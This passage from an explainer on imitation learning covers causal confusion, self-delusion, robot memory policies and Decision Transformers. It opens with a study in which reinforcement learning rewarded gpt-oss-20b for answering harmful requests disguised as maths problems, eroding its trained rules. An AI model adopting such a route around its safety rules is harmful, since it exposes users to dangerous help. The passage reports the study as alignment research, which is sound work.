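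Teaching a model reasons for its rules doesn't seem to stop it from learning to break them once training rewards doing so. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of gpt-oss-20b on three sets of principles containing the same five rules. One set gave no reasons, another told the model to follow the rules because they were its rules, and the third derived the other rules from a rule to favour American interests. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. All three versions learned to answer them, at overlapping rates. National interest is an odd foundation for honesty or avoiding harm, and better reasons might have worked better, but the result still limits what one should expect from Anthropic's method by itself.

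### Evidence that framing gets through

Some experiments show that models respond to how a text presents its content. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written by someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable. The models then leaned towards that belief in parts of a questionnaire that the training had not covered. For three of the models, the researchers presented the same sentences in four ways. Llama-3.1-8B leaned towards the trained belief by 22 percentage points when the sentences were its own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 when they were entries in a thought record and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet.

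All three models showed the same order, and the weakest presentation kept between 51 and 61 per cent of the full effect. The models learned to predict the sentences about equally well each time, so the presentation affected how far they generalised from the text more than how well they learned it. None of the four versions called the thoughts mistaken, although cognitive therapy worksheets usually list such thoughts so that the patient can question them. Stating explicitly that the thoughts are wrong might weaken the effect further, or the models might reproduce that statement along with the thoughts, as happened with the warnings in Enkhbayar's outputs.

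*Story Imprinting* includes a test that changes only the narration of a story and keeps the behaviour the same. The researchers used one pool of dialogues to write stories about a helper who gives good advice on both spreadsheets and emotional troubles. The helper never states a preference, but in some versions small gestures, such as a pause over the keyboard, suggest that the helper dislikes spreadsheets, and in others gestures suggest that the helper enjoys them. When asked to choose between tasks, Kimi-K2.6 picked the spreadsheet task 16 per cent of the time after stories suggesting dislike, 66 per cent after stories suggesting enjoyment, and 43 per cent after stories with neutral narration.

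Changing the attitude a text expresses toward an action, without changing the action itself, can therefore alter what a model later chooses. In this case the attitude was the helper's, and the model adopted it along with the helper's other traits. A narrator who disapproves of a character is a different case, because the model would have to adopt the narrator's attitude instead of copying the character, as it is otherwise inclined to do.

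Work on *implicit meta-learning* is the best reason to think a label could achieve this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) use the term for a model learning to absorb more from text whose markers indicate reliability. If statements with one marker have generally agreed with the rest of the training data and statements with another have not, the model comes to absorb more from new statements with the first marker. The training loss favours this because only true statements help the model predict other text.

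That reason is weaker for actions. The person in the text still took the condemned action, so a model doesn't predict that passage any better by not learning the action. Not learning it could improve predictions elsewhere, if other texts show people reading a warning and then avoiding what it warns about. Pretraining data must contain many such cases, yet Llama-3.2-3B still reproduced the flagged code. Markers don't always work for facts either. *Story Imprinting* cites a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues in which the credibility of the people behind a claim made little difference to whether a model learned to treat it as true.

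### Punishment on its own

None of these experiments keeps an action fixed and varies only the consequences for the person who did it, and published examples of that design are hard to find. The method behind *Story Imprinting* would suit this design because it produces the dialogue before the narration. One could write three endings for the same sabotage dialogues, in which the helper is thanked, goes unnoticed, or loses his job when the harm is discovered. One could then train a separate copy of a model on each set of stories and test all three with the same abusive users.

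At the point in a story where the helper gives the harmful advice, a perfect imitator would sabotage equally often in all three cases, because the ending comes later. Any difference in the chats would have to come from how the model generalises. A helper who ends in disgrace may seem less like the assistant than one who is thanked at the end, and by the affinity effect the model would then copy him less. A proper test of this would need stories that describe the three helpers in the same way up to the ending.

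Stories could also show what characters do after they are punished. Suppose every saboteur loses his job after the first offence and gives honest advice in his next job. A model trained on these stories would learn that honest advice follows dismissal. In a new chat, nobody has punished the model yet, so it would have learned to respond to an insult as the characters first did, with sabotage.

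## How does imitation mistake correlation for cause?

Besides copying actions whatever their results, an imitator can be wrong about why the demonstrator acted. *Causal confusion* is a clone's reliance on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. It differs from consequence-blindness, which concerns the action's results. A consequence-blind clone of a careless driver drives carelessly too. Causal confusion can produce errors the demonstrator would not make, so a clone of a careful driver may hit a pedestrian whom the driver would have avoided.

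Both problems come from the same loss, which falls when the learner uses any pattern that helps it predict the recorded action. Relying on a light that comes on with the brake can lower the loss almost as much as relying on the pedestrian who made the driver brake.

### A brake light on the dashboard

De Haan and colleagues illustrate causal confusion with two models trained to imitate the same driver. Model A receives images showing the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only Model B drives well on the road. Model A has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light only comes on once the car is braking.

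The penalty for this mistake can be small, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in a 200-frame recording the driver cruises for 100 frames, then brakes for 100 because a pedestrian has stepped out. The light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame, so it is off in 101 frames, and the driver brakes in only one of those. A model that uses no input gives braking a probability of one half, and its average penalty is 0.69 per frame. A model that uses only the light has an average penalty of 0.03. Using the pedestrian instead would reduce the penalty to zero, but for a network that already uses the light, that is an improvement of only 0.03 per frame.

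On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes. While the light is off, the model gives braking a probability of 1 in 101, whether or not anyone is in front of the car. If the model always takes the more probable action, it never brakes. Testing it on a held-back part of the recording would not expose the mistake, because the expert is driving there too and the light still matches the brake.

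De Haan and colleagues draw a causal graph of imitation in which arrows run from the previous situation and action to everything the driver sees now. Some of these things, such as the pedestrian, also have an arrow to the driver's next action, but the light does not. The light and the next action still correlate because both depend on the previous situation and action, which are therefore a *confounder*, a factor that influences two others and so makes them correlate. Once the clone takes over, the previous actions are its own, and the correlation in the recording may no longer hold.

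A clone that fits the recording learns p(action | scene). To cope with unfamiliar situations, it needs p(action | do(scene)), the way the driver would respond if someone intervened to set up the scene. Putting a pedestrian on the road would make the driver brake, but switching on the brake light by hand would not. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, a model that correctly predicts the driver's response to every such intervention must have the correct causal graph.

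### More information, worse results

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of five standard control tasks to produce the effect on purpose. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. The other three tasks are the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The previous action appeared as an extra number among the measurements in MountainCar and Hopper, and as a small symbol on the screen in the games. One clone received this input, while a comparison clone received random noise in place of the extra number, or the unmarked screen. Both clones had the same network design and learned from the same demonstrations, which came from programs trained by reinforcement learning.

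Every clone predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the comparison clones' rewards approached the expert's. The clones that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone with the symbol predicted held-out actions better than the comparison clone but scored worse when it played.

The researchers planted the misleading cue in these tests, but driving records contain similar cues naturally, since a car's recent path shows what its driver has just been doing. De Haan and colleagues report results from Wang and colleagues, who trained clones to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V using overhead images, with and without the car's recent path. Adding the path improved validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error on held-out data, from 0.989 to 0.834. But the distance driven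 fell from 268.95 to 144.92, and collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49, although the collision counts varied widely. One would expect this combination of better prediction and worse driving from causal confusion, but the comparison does not identify which feature of the path misled the clone.

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes another, naturally occurring cue. A clone of a Pong player relied on the on-screen score and played poorly when the researchers covered it. A clone trained with the score covered also played well when the score was visible.

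### Testing the candidate causes

Recordings alone may not show which cues are causes. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gave about the expert's next action. The planted cue gave 0.65 bits, more than one of the two real causes (0.38) and nearly as much as the other (0.71). A standard statistical test for causes checks whether an input is still informative once the previous situation and action are known. All three inputs then gave less than 0.03 bits, because the present situation can be calculated from the previous one using the game's physics. By this test, the expert would appear to respond to none of them.

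Their remedy is to train a clone for every possible set of causes and then test the clones. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ such sets, each represented by a candidate graph. MountainCar's three inputs give eight graphs, and Pong has about a billion, even after another network compresses the screen into 30 numbers. A single network serves as all the clones. At each training step, the program draws a random list of ones and zeros, blanks out the inputs marked zero, and gives the network the list and the remaining inputs. The network learns to predict the expert's action from any subset of inputs, and fixing the list after training turns it into the clone for one graph.

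If the expert is available, the program runs the clones, finds situations where they disagree most, and queries the expert for the right action. It then gives more weight to the graphs whose clones best match the expert's answers. Otherwise, the program runs different clones for whole episodes and records their returns. It fits a regression to the returns to estimate how much each input helps or hurts, then drops the inputs that hurt.

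Choosing causes by returns identified the correct ones in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, it made the clone perform as well as one that had never seen the symbol, and it also helped in Enduro. Asking the expert worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. The researchers think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward. Both methods need inputs that represent causes and cues separately. When the researchers blended MountainCar's three inputs, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

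The demonstrations and the loss are the same as in plain imitation, but the program chooses among the clones by their returns, so its choice depends on how their actions turn out. Reversing the sign of every reward would leave the set of clones unchanged, but the program would pick a different one.

The final testing stage seems to provide most of the benefit of de Haan and colleagues' method. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* compared methods on 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, scoring random play as 0 and human play as 100. Plain cloning averaged 73.2, and de Haan and colleagues' method without its testing stage averaged 71.7. The paper's own method averaged 105.6 without any practice in the games. It divides each image into objects and hides whole objects at random during training, so that the clone cannot depend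 on any single one.

Even when a method uses returns to select a policy, it selects only among imitations. The gambler in the logbook always faces the same situation, so there are no inputs to hide, and every candidate clone takes each action a third of the time. Since the candidates all behave the same way, comparing their returns can't identify a better one, so correcting a clone's model of what causes the gambler's actions does not stop the clone from gambling.

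### Copying the previous action

The previous action is probably the most common source of causal confusion outside the laboratory too. A clone that sees several recent observations can work out what the expert just did, and it learns to repeat it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, and they expect it when an expert's actions rarely change and recent observations reveal them. For a driver waiting at a red light, repeating the last action is correct at every moment except when the light turns green, so a clone that only repeats itself will never set off.

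In a test for copying, clones were trained to control six simulated robots from pairs of successive observations, and a separate network then tried to predict each action from the nine before it. The clones' actions were more predictable than the experts' in all six tasks. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Some clones trained on HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move. Even so, plain cloning did better with two observations than with one in five of the six tasks, because the extra observation that made copying possible also revealed the robot's speed.

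A driver who was braking a moment ago usually still has a reason to brake, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information that helps predict the next one. Wen and colleagues train the clone against a second network, which learns to reconstruct the previous action from the expert's next action and the clone's internal representation. They train the clone to make this reconstruction less accurate, which removes only the information about the previous action that the next action does not already contain.

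In Hopper, this made the clone about ten times worse at predicting held-out expert actions, but its reward rose from 293 to 683. Also limiting how much information the clone could use raised its reward to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. A clone can come closer to the expert's results while predicting the expert's actions less accurately. The method did not significantly improve results when robots acted from camera images, as most real robots do.

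### The prize and the frog

The confused driving clone imitates imperfectly, because to reach zero loss it would have to brake in the first frame that shows a pedestrian, when the light is still off. Ortega and colleagues describe a different error that even a perfect imitator makes.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. The record includes which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In half of the entries, the expert opens box 1 and finds the prize, and in the other half, the same happens with box 2.

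A perfect imitator picks each box half the time, as the expert did. Suppose it picks box 1, which we write as a = 1, and then predicts what is inside. The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it is not, so Bayes' rule gives

P(prize | a = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The imitator now predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. If it had picked box 2, it would have predicted the prize there with the same certainty. It is treating its own action as evidence about the world, which Ortega and colleagues call *self-delusion*.

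Unlike the expert, the imitator picked at random, so its choice is an intervention and leaves the odds on the two boxes unchanged:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The imitator cannot get this second number from the record alone. Suppose someone puts the prize in the expert's box only after the expert has chosen it. The record would look the same, but someone picking at random would now find the prize every time. To tell these cases apart, the imitator has to know whether the prize was placed before or after the choice.

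The logbook avoids this problem because its gambler picks at random. Suppose another gambler can foresee how the big gamble will turn out, takes it whenever it will pay +5, and otherwise plays safe. This gambler averages +3. An imitator that matches the frequency of each action exactly, but can't foresee when the big gamble will pay, averages −2. An imitator is guaranteed to do as well as its demonstrator only if it matches whole trajectories, and some of this imitator's gambles end in −15, which never happened to the gambler.

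Choosing actions by their recorded results does even worse here. In this gambler's record, the big gamble always pays +5 and "safe" always pays +1. A system that predicted each action's result from the record and chose the better one would take the big gamble every time and average −5. Ortega and colleagues remark that conditioning on a desired goal has the same flaw.

The delusion disappears if the imitator has access to everything that guided the expert. Once it has the prize's location, its own choice of box adds no information, so it makes the same prediction whether it observes an action or sets it. There is also no delusion if nothing hidden influences both the choice and the result. If other observations reveal most of what the expert knew, the error remains but is small.

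Much text records choices that depended on something the reader cannot see. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a successful stock trader who relies on private data. A model trained only on the trades and profits learns that profit follows whatever this trader buys, so it predicts that any trade it makes itself will also be profitable. The paper extends the argument to language models, which take their own earlier words as input. If a model writes, as a guess, that Maxwell is the author of a text, it then treats that statement as evidence, because a person who wrote it would probably have known. A prompt that already settles the question leaves little room for this error.

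### When a longer history helps

An imitator's own actions can keep confirming a mistaken belief that later observations should correct. Ortega and colleagues show this with a player who repeatedly chooses among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best and plays it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent.

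Suppose an imitator plays arm 3 and wins nothing. If arm 3 is the best, the probability that the expert would play it and lose is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If arm 1 is the best, it is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. An imitator that treats its own play as the expert's therefore doubles its odds on arm 3 against arm 1, even though it just lost on arm 3. If it treats the play as an intervention, only the loss counts as evidence. The probability of losing on arm 3 is 0.25 if arm 3 is the best and 0.75 if arm 1 is, so the odds on arm 3 fall to a third of their previous value. In three sample runs of twenty rounds, the imitator that treated its plays as the expert's settled on a wrong arm twice. The corrected version had moved mostly to the best arm by the end of all three.

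Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, use this game to explain why a longer history helps some learners and harms others. In one version, the deluded imitator was right a fifth of the time after 2,000 rounds, no better than chance, while the corrected one matched the expert. Small changes in the reliability of the expert or of the feedback could make the deluded imitator fail instead of succeed. It succeeded in more settings when the expert made more mistakes, since an erratic expert's choices are weaker evidence of which arm is best.

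The researchers trace the difference to whose actions the learner sees during training. A clone trained on a fixed record sees only histories that the expert produced. DAgger, a widely used alternative, lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, so the learner also sees histories that contain its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues prove that such a learner can match the expert's average reward in the long run if the history eventually reveals what the expert knew and if early mistakes are reversible. A clone trained on a fixed record has no such guarantee, and on some problems its early errors lower its performance for the rest of the run.

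They tested this on two simulated running robots, where only the expert knew the target speed from the start. Adding the last five steps to the input made ordinary clones worse but caused no sharp decline under DAgger. They also doubt that remedies based only on recordings, such as Wen and colleagues', will necessarily work outside simulation. The earlier experiments on causal confusion partly support practice as a cure. There, GAIL, a method that practises until its trajectories resemble the expert's, did about as well with the misleading cue as without it. However, it needed about 1,500 episodes in Hopper and never rose above chance in the Atari games.

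Ortega and colleagues propose a similar form of training, in which the model acts and the expert then reveals what it would have done at that point. The loss scores the probability the model gave to the expert's action, but the history continues from the model's action. They consider doing the same from recordings alone an open problem. Once the model departs from a recording, it no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from an expert who knew something different, so collecting more recordings does not help.

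### Large robot policies

Most robot builders have avoided misleading histories by leaving them out. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that today's large robot systems act on a single camera frame or a few recent ones. A robot built this way cannot remember which drawers it has already searched. But when the researchers gave a robot policy every past frame in their memory tasks, it never succeeded.

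Directly copying the previous action may be less of a problem than it used to be. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well a robot's last action predicts its next. Older imitation policies, which output a single estimate of the right action, acted more predictably than the demonstrators. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, were far less predictable than the demonstrators and seemed to make too little use of the past. Training diffusion policies with long histories to predict their past actions as well as future ones roughly tripled their success rate.

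Histories still cause problems on real robots. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key or putting exactly two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl.

| What the policy sees | Average success |
|---|---|
| Current view only | 14.4% |
| Evenly spaced past frames | 12.8% |
| The same frames, with training to reconstruct past actions | 31.8% |
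| A few key moments picked by a vision-language model | 53.6% |

When given evenly spaced frames from its history, the robot sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper. Mark and colleagues attribute this to demonstrations that cover too few of the histories a robot can encounter. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled demonstrators rarely produce the histories that a robot produces when it makes mistakes. Reducing a history to a few key moments, such as each successful scoop, makes the robot's runs look more like the demonstrations.

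An experiment with a simulated keypad supports this explanation. The researchers trained a policy to track how many buttons it had pressed, which it needed to know. This improved its count on unseen demonstrations, but on its own runs the count's accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent and its success rate from 56 to 19 per cent. On one of the real tasks, the policy with evenly spaced frames matched the key-moment policy once it had enough demonstrations. More data can fix that kind of confusion, but self-delusion would persist however many recordings the policy learned from.

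A robot that sees only the present can also mistake correlation for cause. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robot models that had learned to pack a fast-food order, burgers first and then fries. From the training data, the models had apparently learned to treat a single remaining burger as the signal to start on the fries. In altered versions of the task, the models skipped the burger they should have packed and reached for the fries.

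Robots may also ignore instructions. *APT* (2026) shows that a policy that looks only at the scene has an average loss at most H higher than one that also uses the instruction, where H is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. The loss therefore does little to discourage ignoring the instruction when the scene nearly determines it. If a kitchen scene comes with one instruction 99 per cent of the time and another the rest of the time, H is only 0.056. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tested policies in scenes where a visual cue no longer matched the instruction as it had in training. The ordinary policy followed the cue and carried out the wrong task.

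More varied data may be the most practical answer to this problem. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave a large robot policy a video memory of recent events and a written summary of earlier ones. The policy completed tasks lasting up to fifteen minutes, and it matched the same policy without memory on difficult tasks that don't require it. The researchers credit their training data, which mixed internet video with robot recordings of varying speed and quality, because variety breaks up accidental correlations. Adding the video memory only in the last stage of training worked noticeably worse, which fits their explanation but could also be because the policy had less practice with memory.

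Recordings of varying quality also give a robot more bad actions to copy. For one set of tasks, the same researchers used recordings in which the robot fails and a person then demonstrates a better way. They trained the robot on the correction while keeping the failure in its memory. After failing to pick up a chopstick, for example, the robot learned to try again at a different height.

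## How does conditioning on the outcome change what is learned?

A plain imitator learns to predict an action from the situation alone. In *outcome conditioning*, the model is trained to predict the recorded action from both the situation and the outcome that followed. When someone uses the model, the outcome hasn't happened yet, so the user supplies the outcome they want.

The loss is otherwise the same as in behavioural cloning. If R is the return of the trajectory, it is

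loss = −[ log π(a₁ | s₁, R) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ, R) ]

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) analyses this loss and the policy that results from replacing R with a chosen target. Conditioning on R changes only the policy's input, so every recorded action, including the worst ones, still has weight 1 in the loss.

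Conditioning on the outcome means putting the result before the action in each line of the logbook, as in "Result: +1. Action: safe." The lowest possible penalty for predicting the action then falls from 1.10 to 0.32 per line, because most results reveal the action. The lowest penalty for predicting the result rises by the same amount, so the total for a line is 1.56 in either order. If the model writes the result itself, it draws each result as often as it occurs in the record and still takes each action a third of the time, so it does better only when someone asks for a good result.

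### How a request reweights the data policy

The two orders of the chain rule give the same probability for an action and its return:

p(a | s) × p(R | s, a) = p(R | s) × p(a | s, R)

Dividing by p(R | s) gives the conditioned policy:

p(a | s, R) = p(a | s) × p(R | s, a) / p(R | s)

The denominator is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dropping it gives p(a | s, R) ∝ p(a | s) p(R | s, a), where ∝ means "proportional to".

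The factor p(a | s) is the data policy, and p(R | s, a) is the probability that the return was R when the demonstrator took action a in state s. A plain imitator chooses actions using only the first factor. According to *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), weighting by the second factor favours actions that led to the target return over those that did not.

Both factors limit what a request can do. An action that never occurs in the record has zero probability under the data policy, and no request can raise it. The second factor measures how often an action led to exactly R, which can differ a lot from how good the action is on average. In a long trajectory, the return also depends on what the data policy did afterwards, so a good move followed by the demonstrator's usual mistakes counts as leading to a low return.

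### Asking the logbook for +1

Suppose a user asks for +1, the most that "safe" can pay.

| Action | Share of the record | Chance of +1 | Product | Probability when asked for +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Small gamble | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Big gamble | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to one half, the share of lines that end in +1, and dividing by it gives the last column. The average result is now

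(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

compared with −2.17 for the plain imitator. The request has removed the big gamble altogether. It hasn't removed the small gamble, which paid +1 half the time by luck. A Decision Transformer, a model described below, came close to this figure when Paster and colleagues trained it on the original gambling environment. It averaged −0.02 at best, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three runs.

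The gambler's habits still affect the model's choices. If the record contained four times as many small gambles as safe choices, the product for the small gamble would be twice the product for the safe choice, and a model asked for +1 would take the small gamble two thirds of the time.

Unlike a plain imitator, the conditioned model acts differently if the recorded results change. Suppose someone swaps the payoffs of "safe" and the big gamble in the finished record. When asked for +1, the conditioned model would take the big gamble two thirds of the time and never play safe.

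The loss still doesn't favor one result over another. The model learns which actions go with which results, and the preference for a particular result comes from the user's request. When asked for −15, the model takes the big gamble every time, and it has learned to do this as thoroughly as it has learned to play safe.

### From upside-down reinforcement learning to the Decision Transformer

Many reinforcement learning methods predict how much reward an action will bring. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed making reward an input and the action the output. The network receives its current observation and a command to collect a certain reward within a certain time, and it produces probabilities for its next action.

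The training examples are made in hindsight from the system's past actions. Between any two past moments, the system collected some amount of reward, so its actions between them correctly demonstrate how to collect that amount in that time. A record of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such pairs, and each gives a training example.

Schmidhuber also describes a switch that changes the command from "this much reward" to "more than this much". Asking for more can give a worse result. In the logbook, a request for any result above zero leads to "safe" half the time and to each gamble a quarter of the time, with an average of −1.38. Asking for exactly +1 gives a better average because it excludes the big gamble.

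In upside-down reinforcement learning, the system gathers its own training data by acting on ambitious commands, such as to collect twice as much reward as it ever has. It trains on every attempt, whatever the result. If it is asked for 200 points and gets 60, the attempt becomes an example of how to get 60.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applied outcome conditioning to *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from a fixed record and cannot try out actions itself. Many offline methods estimate an action's value partly from their own estimate of the next situation's value, so an error in one estimate can spread to others. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will also tend to pick overestimated ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the main method used for comparison in the paper, counters this by lowering its estimates for actions missing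 from the record. The Decision Transformer avoids the problem because it doesn't learn values.

### The Decision Transformer step by step

Training starts with the program calculating the *return-to-go* for every step of each recorded trajectory, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. If the gambler plays three times and gets +1, −6 and +5, the returns-to-go are 0, −1 and +5. The sum needs the whole rest of the trajectory, and Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *ACT* that performance fell severely when they cut the recordings into chunks.

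The program then writes each trajectory as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, situation and action:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, … , R_T, s_T, a_T

Chen and colleagues use returns-to-go instead of rewards because the model should choose actions based on the reward it is meant to collect in future, and the rewards themselves include only what it has already collected.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives the last K steps of this sequence as 3K tokens. Separate learned layers turn the returns, situations and actions into vectors of the same size, and a learned vector for the step number is added to each. The network can use only earlier tokens, so when it predicts an action it has the return-to-go and the situation but not the recorded action. If there is a list of possible actions, the penalty is the usual negative logarithm of the probability given to the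 recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from also training the model to predict situations or returns.

To use the model, a user enters a target return as the first return-to-go. After each action, the program subtracts the resulting reward from the target, and the model acts again given the new target and situation. The target therefore still means the reward yet to come, as it did in training. If a user asks for +3 over three plays and the first play wins 1, the remaining target is +2. If the second play then loses 6, the target for the last play rises to +8, which is more than any play in the logbook has paid.

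Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with random walks on a small network of connected points. Each step has a reward of −1 until the walk reaches a goal, so a return-to-go of −3 means that the goal is three steps away along that walk. None of the recorded walks was directed toward a goal, but the model followed shortest paths when it first generated the highest possible return at each point and then the action to match.

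### The original results

Chen and colleagues tested the model on Atari games, on simulated robots using a collection of recorded data called D4RL, and on a puzzle called Key-to-Door. For Atari, they used 500,000 steps, 1 per cent of the experience that another program had gathered while learning to play. The D4RL recordings came from middling policies, from the training of such a policy, or from a mixture of middling and expert policies. In Key-to-Door, the agent must pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third, and every recorded action was random.

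| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| D4RL robots, average of nine data sets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 trajectories | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

On the Atari scale, 0 is the score of random play and 100 is a professional player's score; for the robots, 100 is an expert policy's score. The comparison with plain cloning is the more informative one because it comes close to isolating the effect of the return. On Atari, the clone had the same network and settings as the Decision Transformer and lacked only the returns-to-go. Adding them nearly doubled the score in Breakout, although that score varied widely between runs, and made little difference in Qbert and Seaquest.

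The method also worked well with delayed rewards. When the researchers withheld all reward until the end of each trajectory, CQL's score on one Hopper data set fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's fell only from 107.6 to 107.3. Delaying the rewards doesn't change their total, so the model's initial target means the same as before.

The Decision Transformer's lead over CQL on the robots disappeared in a later comparison. Chen and colleagues had taken CQL's scores from its original paper, which used an earlier version of the data. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) reran CQL on the corrected version, and it averaged 80.6 across the same nine data sets, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer.

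### The same idea without a transformer

In RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning), Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with an ordinary network with two hidden layers, which receives only the current situation and the desired outcome. With average future reward as the outcome, it scored 54.7 across their twelve D4RL robot data sets, against 57.0 for the Decision Transformer. On these tasks, most of the benefit therefore comes from conditioning on the outcome, and little comes from the transformer or the longer history.

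That may not hold for every task. When Chen and colleagues shortened the history given to their model to a single step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong. They suggest that a longer history helps the model identify which of the many policies in the record it is continuing.

The kind of outcome a model is conditioned on can matter more than the network. Emmons and colleagues also trained models to reach a goal, such as a location in a maze or a kitchen with certain tasks done. In a set of mazes for a four-legged robot, the goal-conditioned model scored 53.5 and the reward-conditioned model scored 25.6. In the kitchen, the scores were 54.0 and 1.0. Emmons and colleagues suspect that the spatial information in a goal helps the network generalise. However, goal conditioning, unlike reward conditioning, requires the user to know which situation earns the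 reward.

Good performance also took careful tuning. The network has to represent a policy for every outcome in the record, good or bad, and Emmons and colleagues found that it generally needed to be larger than the networks used in ordinary imitation. Its prediction error on held-out data did not reliably indicate how well it would perform.

### How the method stands now

In recent evaluations, the Decision Transformer still scores well above plain cloning on mixed data, but there is little reason to prefer it to simpler methods or to methods that estimate values. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested it on the nine D4RL robot data sets with all reward moved to the end of each trajectory, a setting that should suit it best. It averaged 75.4, compared with 40.8 for CQL and 38.7 for plain cloning. But cloning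 only the best tenth of the trajectories, with a network half the size and a third of the training time, averaged 78.2 and scored higher on seven of the nine data sets. This difference is small compared with the variation between runs, so it is better evidence that the Decision Transformer has no advantage than that it is worse.

In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) compared the Decision Transformer with two value-based methods, CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), on a simulated four-legged robot. With a reward at every step, at least one of the value-based methods beat the Decision Transformer on each of the four data sets. They then replaced the rewards with one label per trajectory, 1 for the top quarter and 0 for the rest. With these labels, on a mixture of middling and expert recordings, the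 Decision Transformer scored 120.6, CQL 103.4 and IQL 86.0.

On that mixture, the Decision Transformer did much better with the coarse label than with the full rewards, which had given it a score of 90.2. This may be because the label is an easier target. A label of 1 covers anything in the top quarter, and the record contains many such examples, whereas few trajectories match any particular return.

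Conditioning adds little when the demonstrator is already good. Rawat simulated a shop that sets prices for 30 units of perishable stock over 20 periods. The recorded prices followed a sensible rule with some random variation. Plain cloning earned 96.8 per cent of the best possible return. The two conditioned methods, RvS and the Decision Transformer, earned 97.0 and 96.3 per cent, and CQL earned 92.6. When Rawat made the recorded prices almost entirely random, both conditioned methods fell to 86 per cent, while plain cloning stayed at 95 per cent or above. The random prices were spread evenly over the options, so the sensible price was probably still the most common one in each situation, and cloning could learn it. The conditioned models had to learn from the few trajectories near their high target, and some of those had high returns because customers happened to be eager to buy.

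### What bad examples contribute

A trajectory with a bad outcome is still a valid example of how to reach that outcome. An outcome-conditioned model learns to imitate such trajectories when given a low target, and this need not affect what it does when given a high one.

In the logbook, bad examples have no effect. The three lines that end in +1 contain two safe choices and one small gamble, which already gives the probabilities of two thirds and one third. Deleting the other three lines would change both factors in the formula, but the changes cancel out. A learner that only counted cases would therefore do just as well by imitating only the lines with the requested result.

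A neural network can benefit from bad trajectories because it uses the same weights for every target. It learns from them what situations look like and how actions vary with the return, and some of this carries over to high targets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' analysis allows for such transfer if the set of policies the network can represent is small and well structured. A long trajectory with a low total return can also contain useful examples for a high target. If it starts badly and then goes well, its later steps have high returns-to-go.

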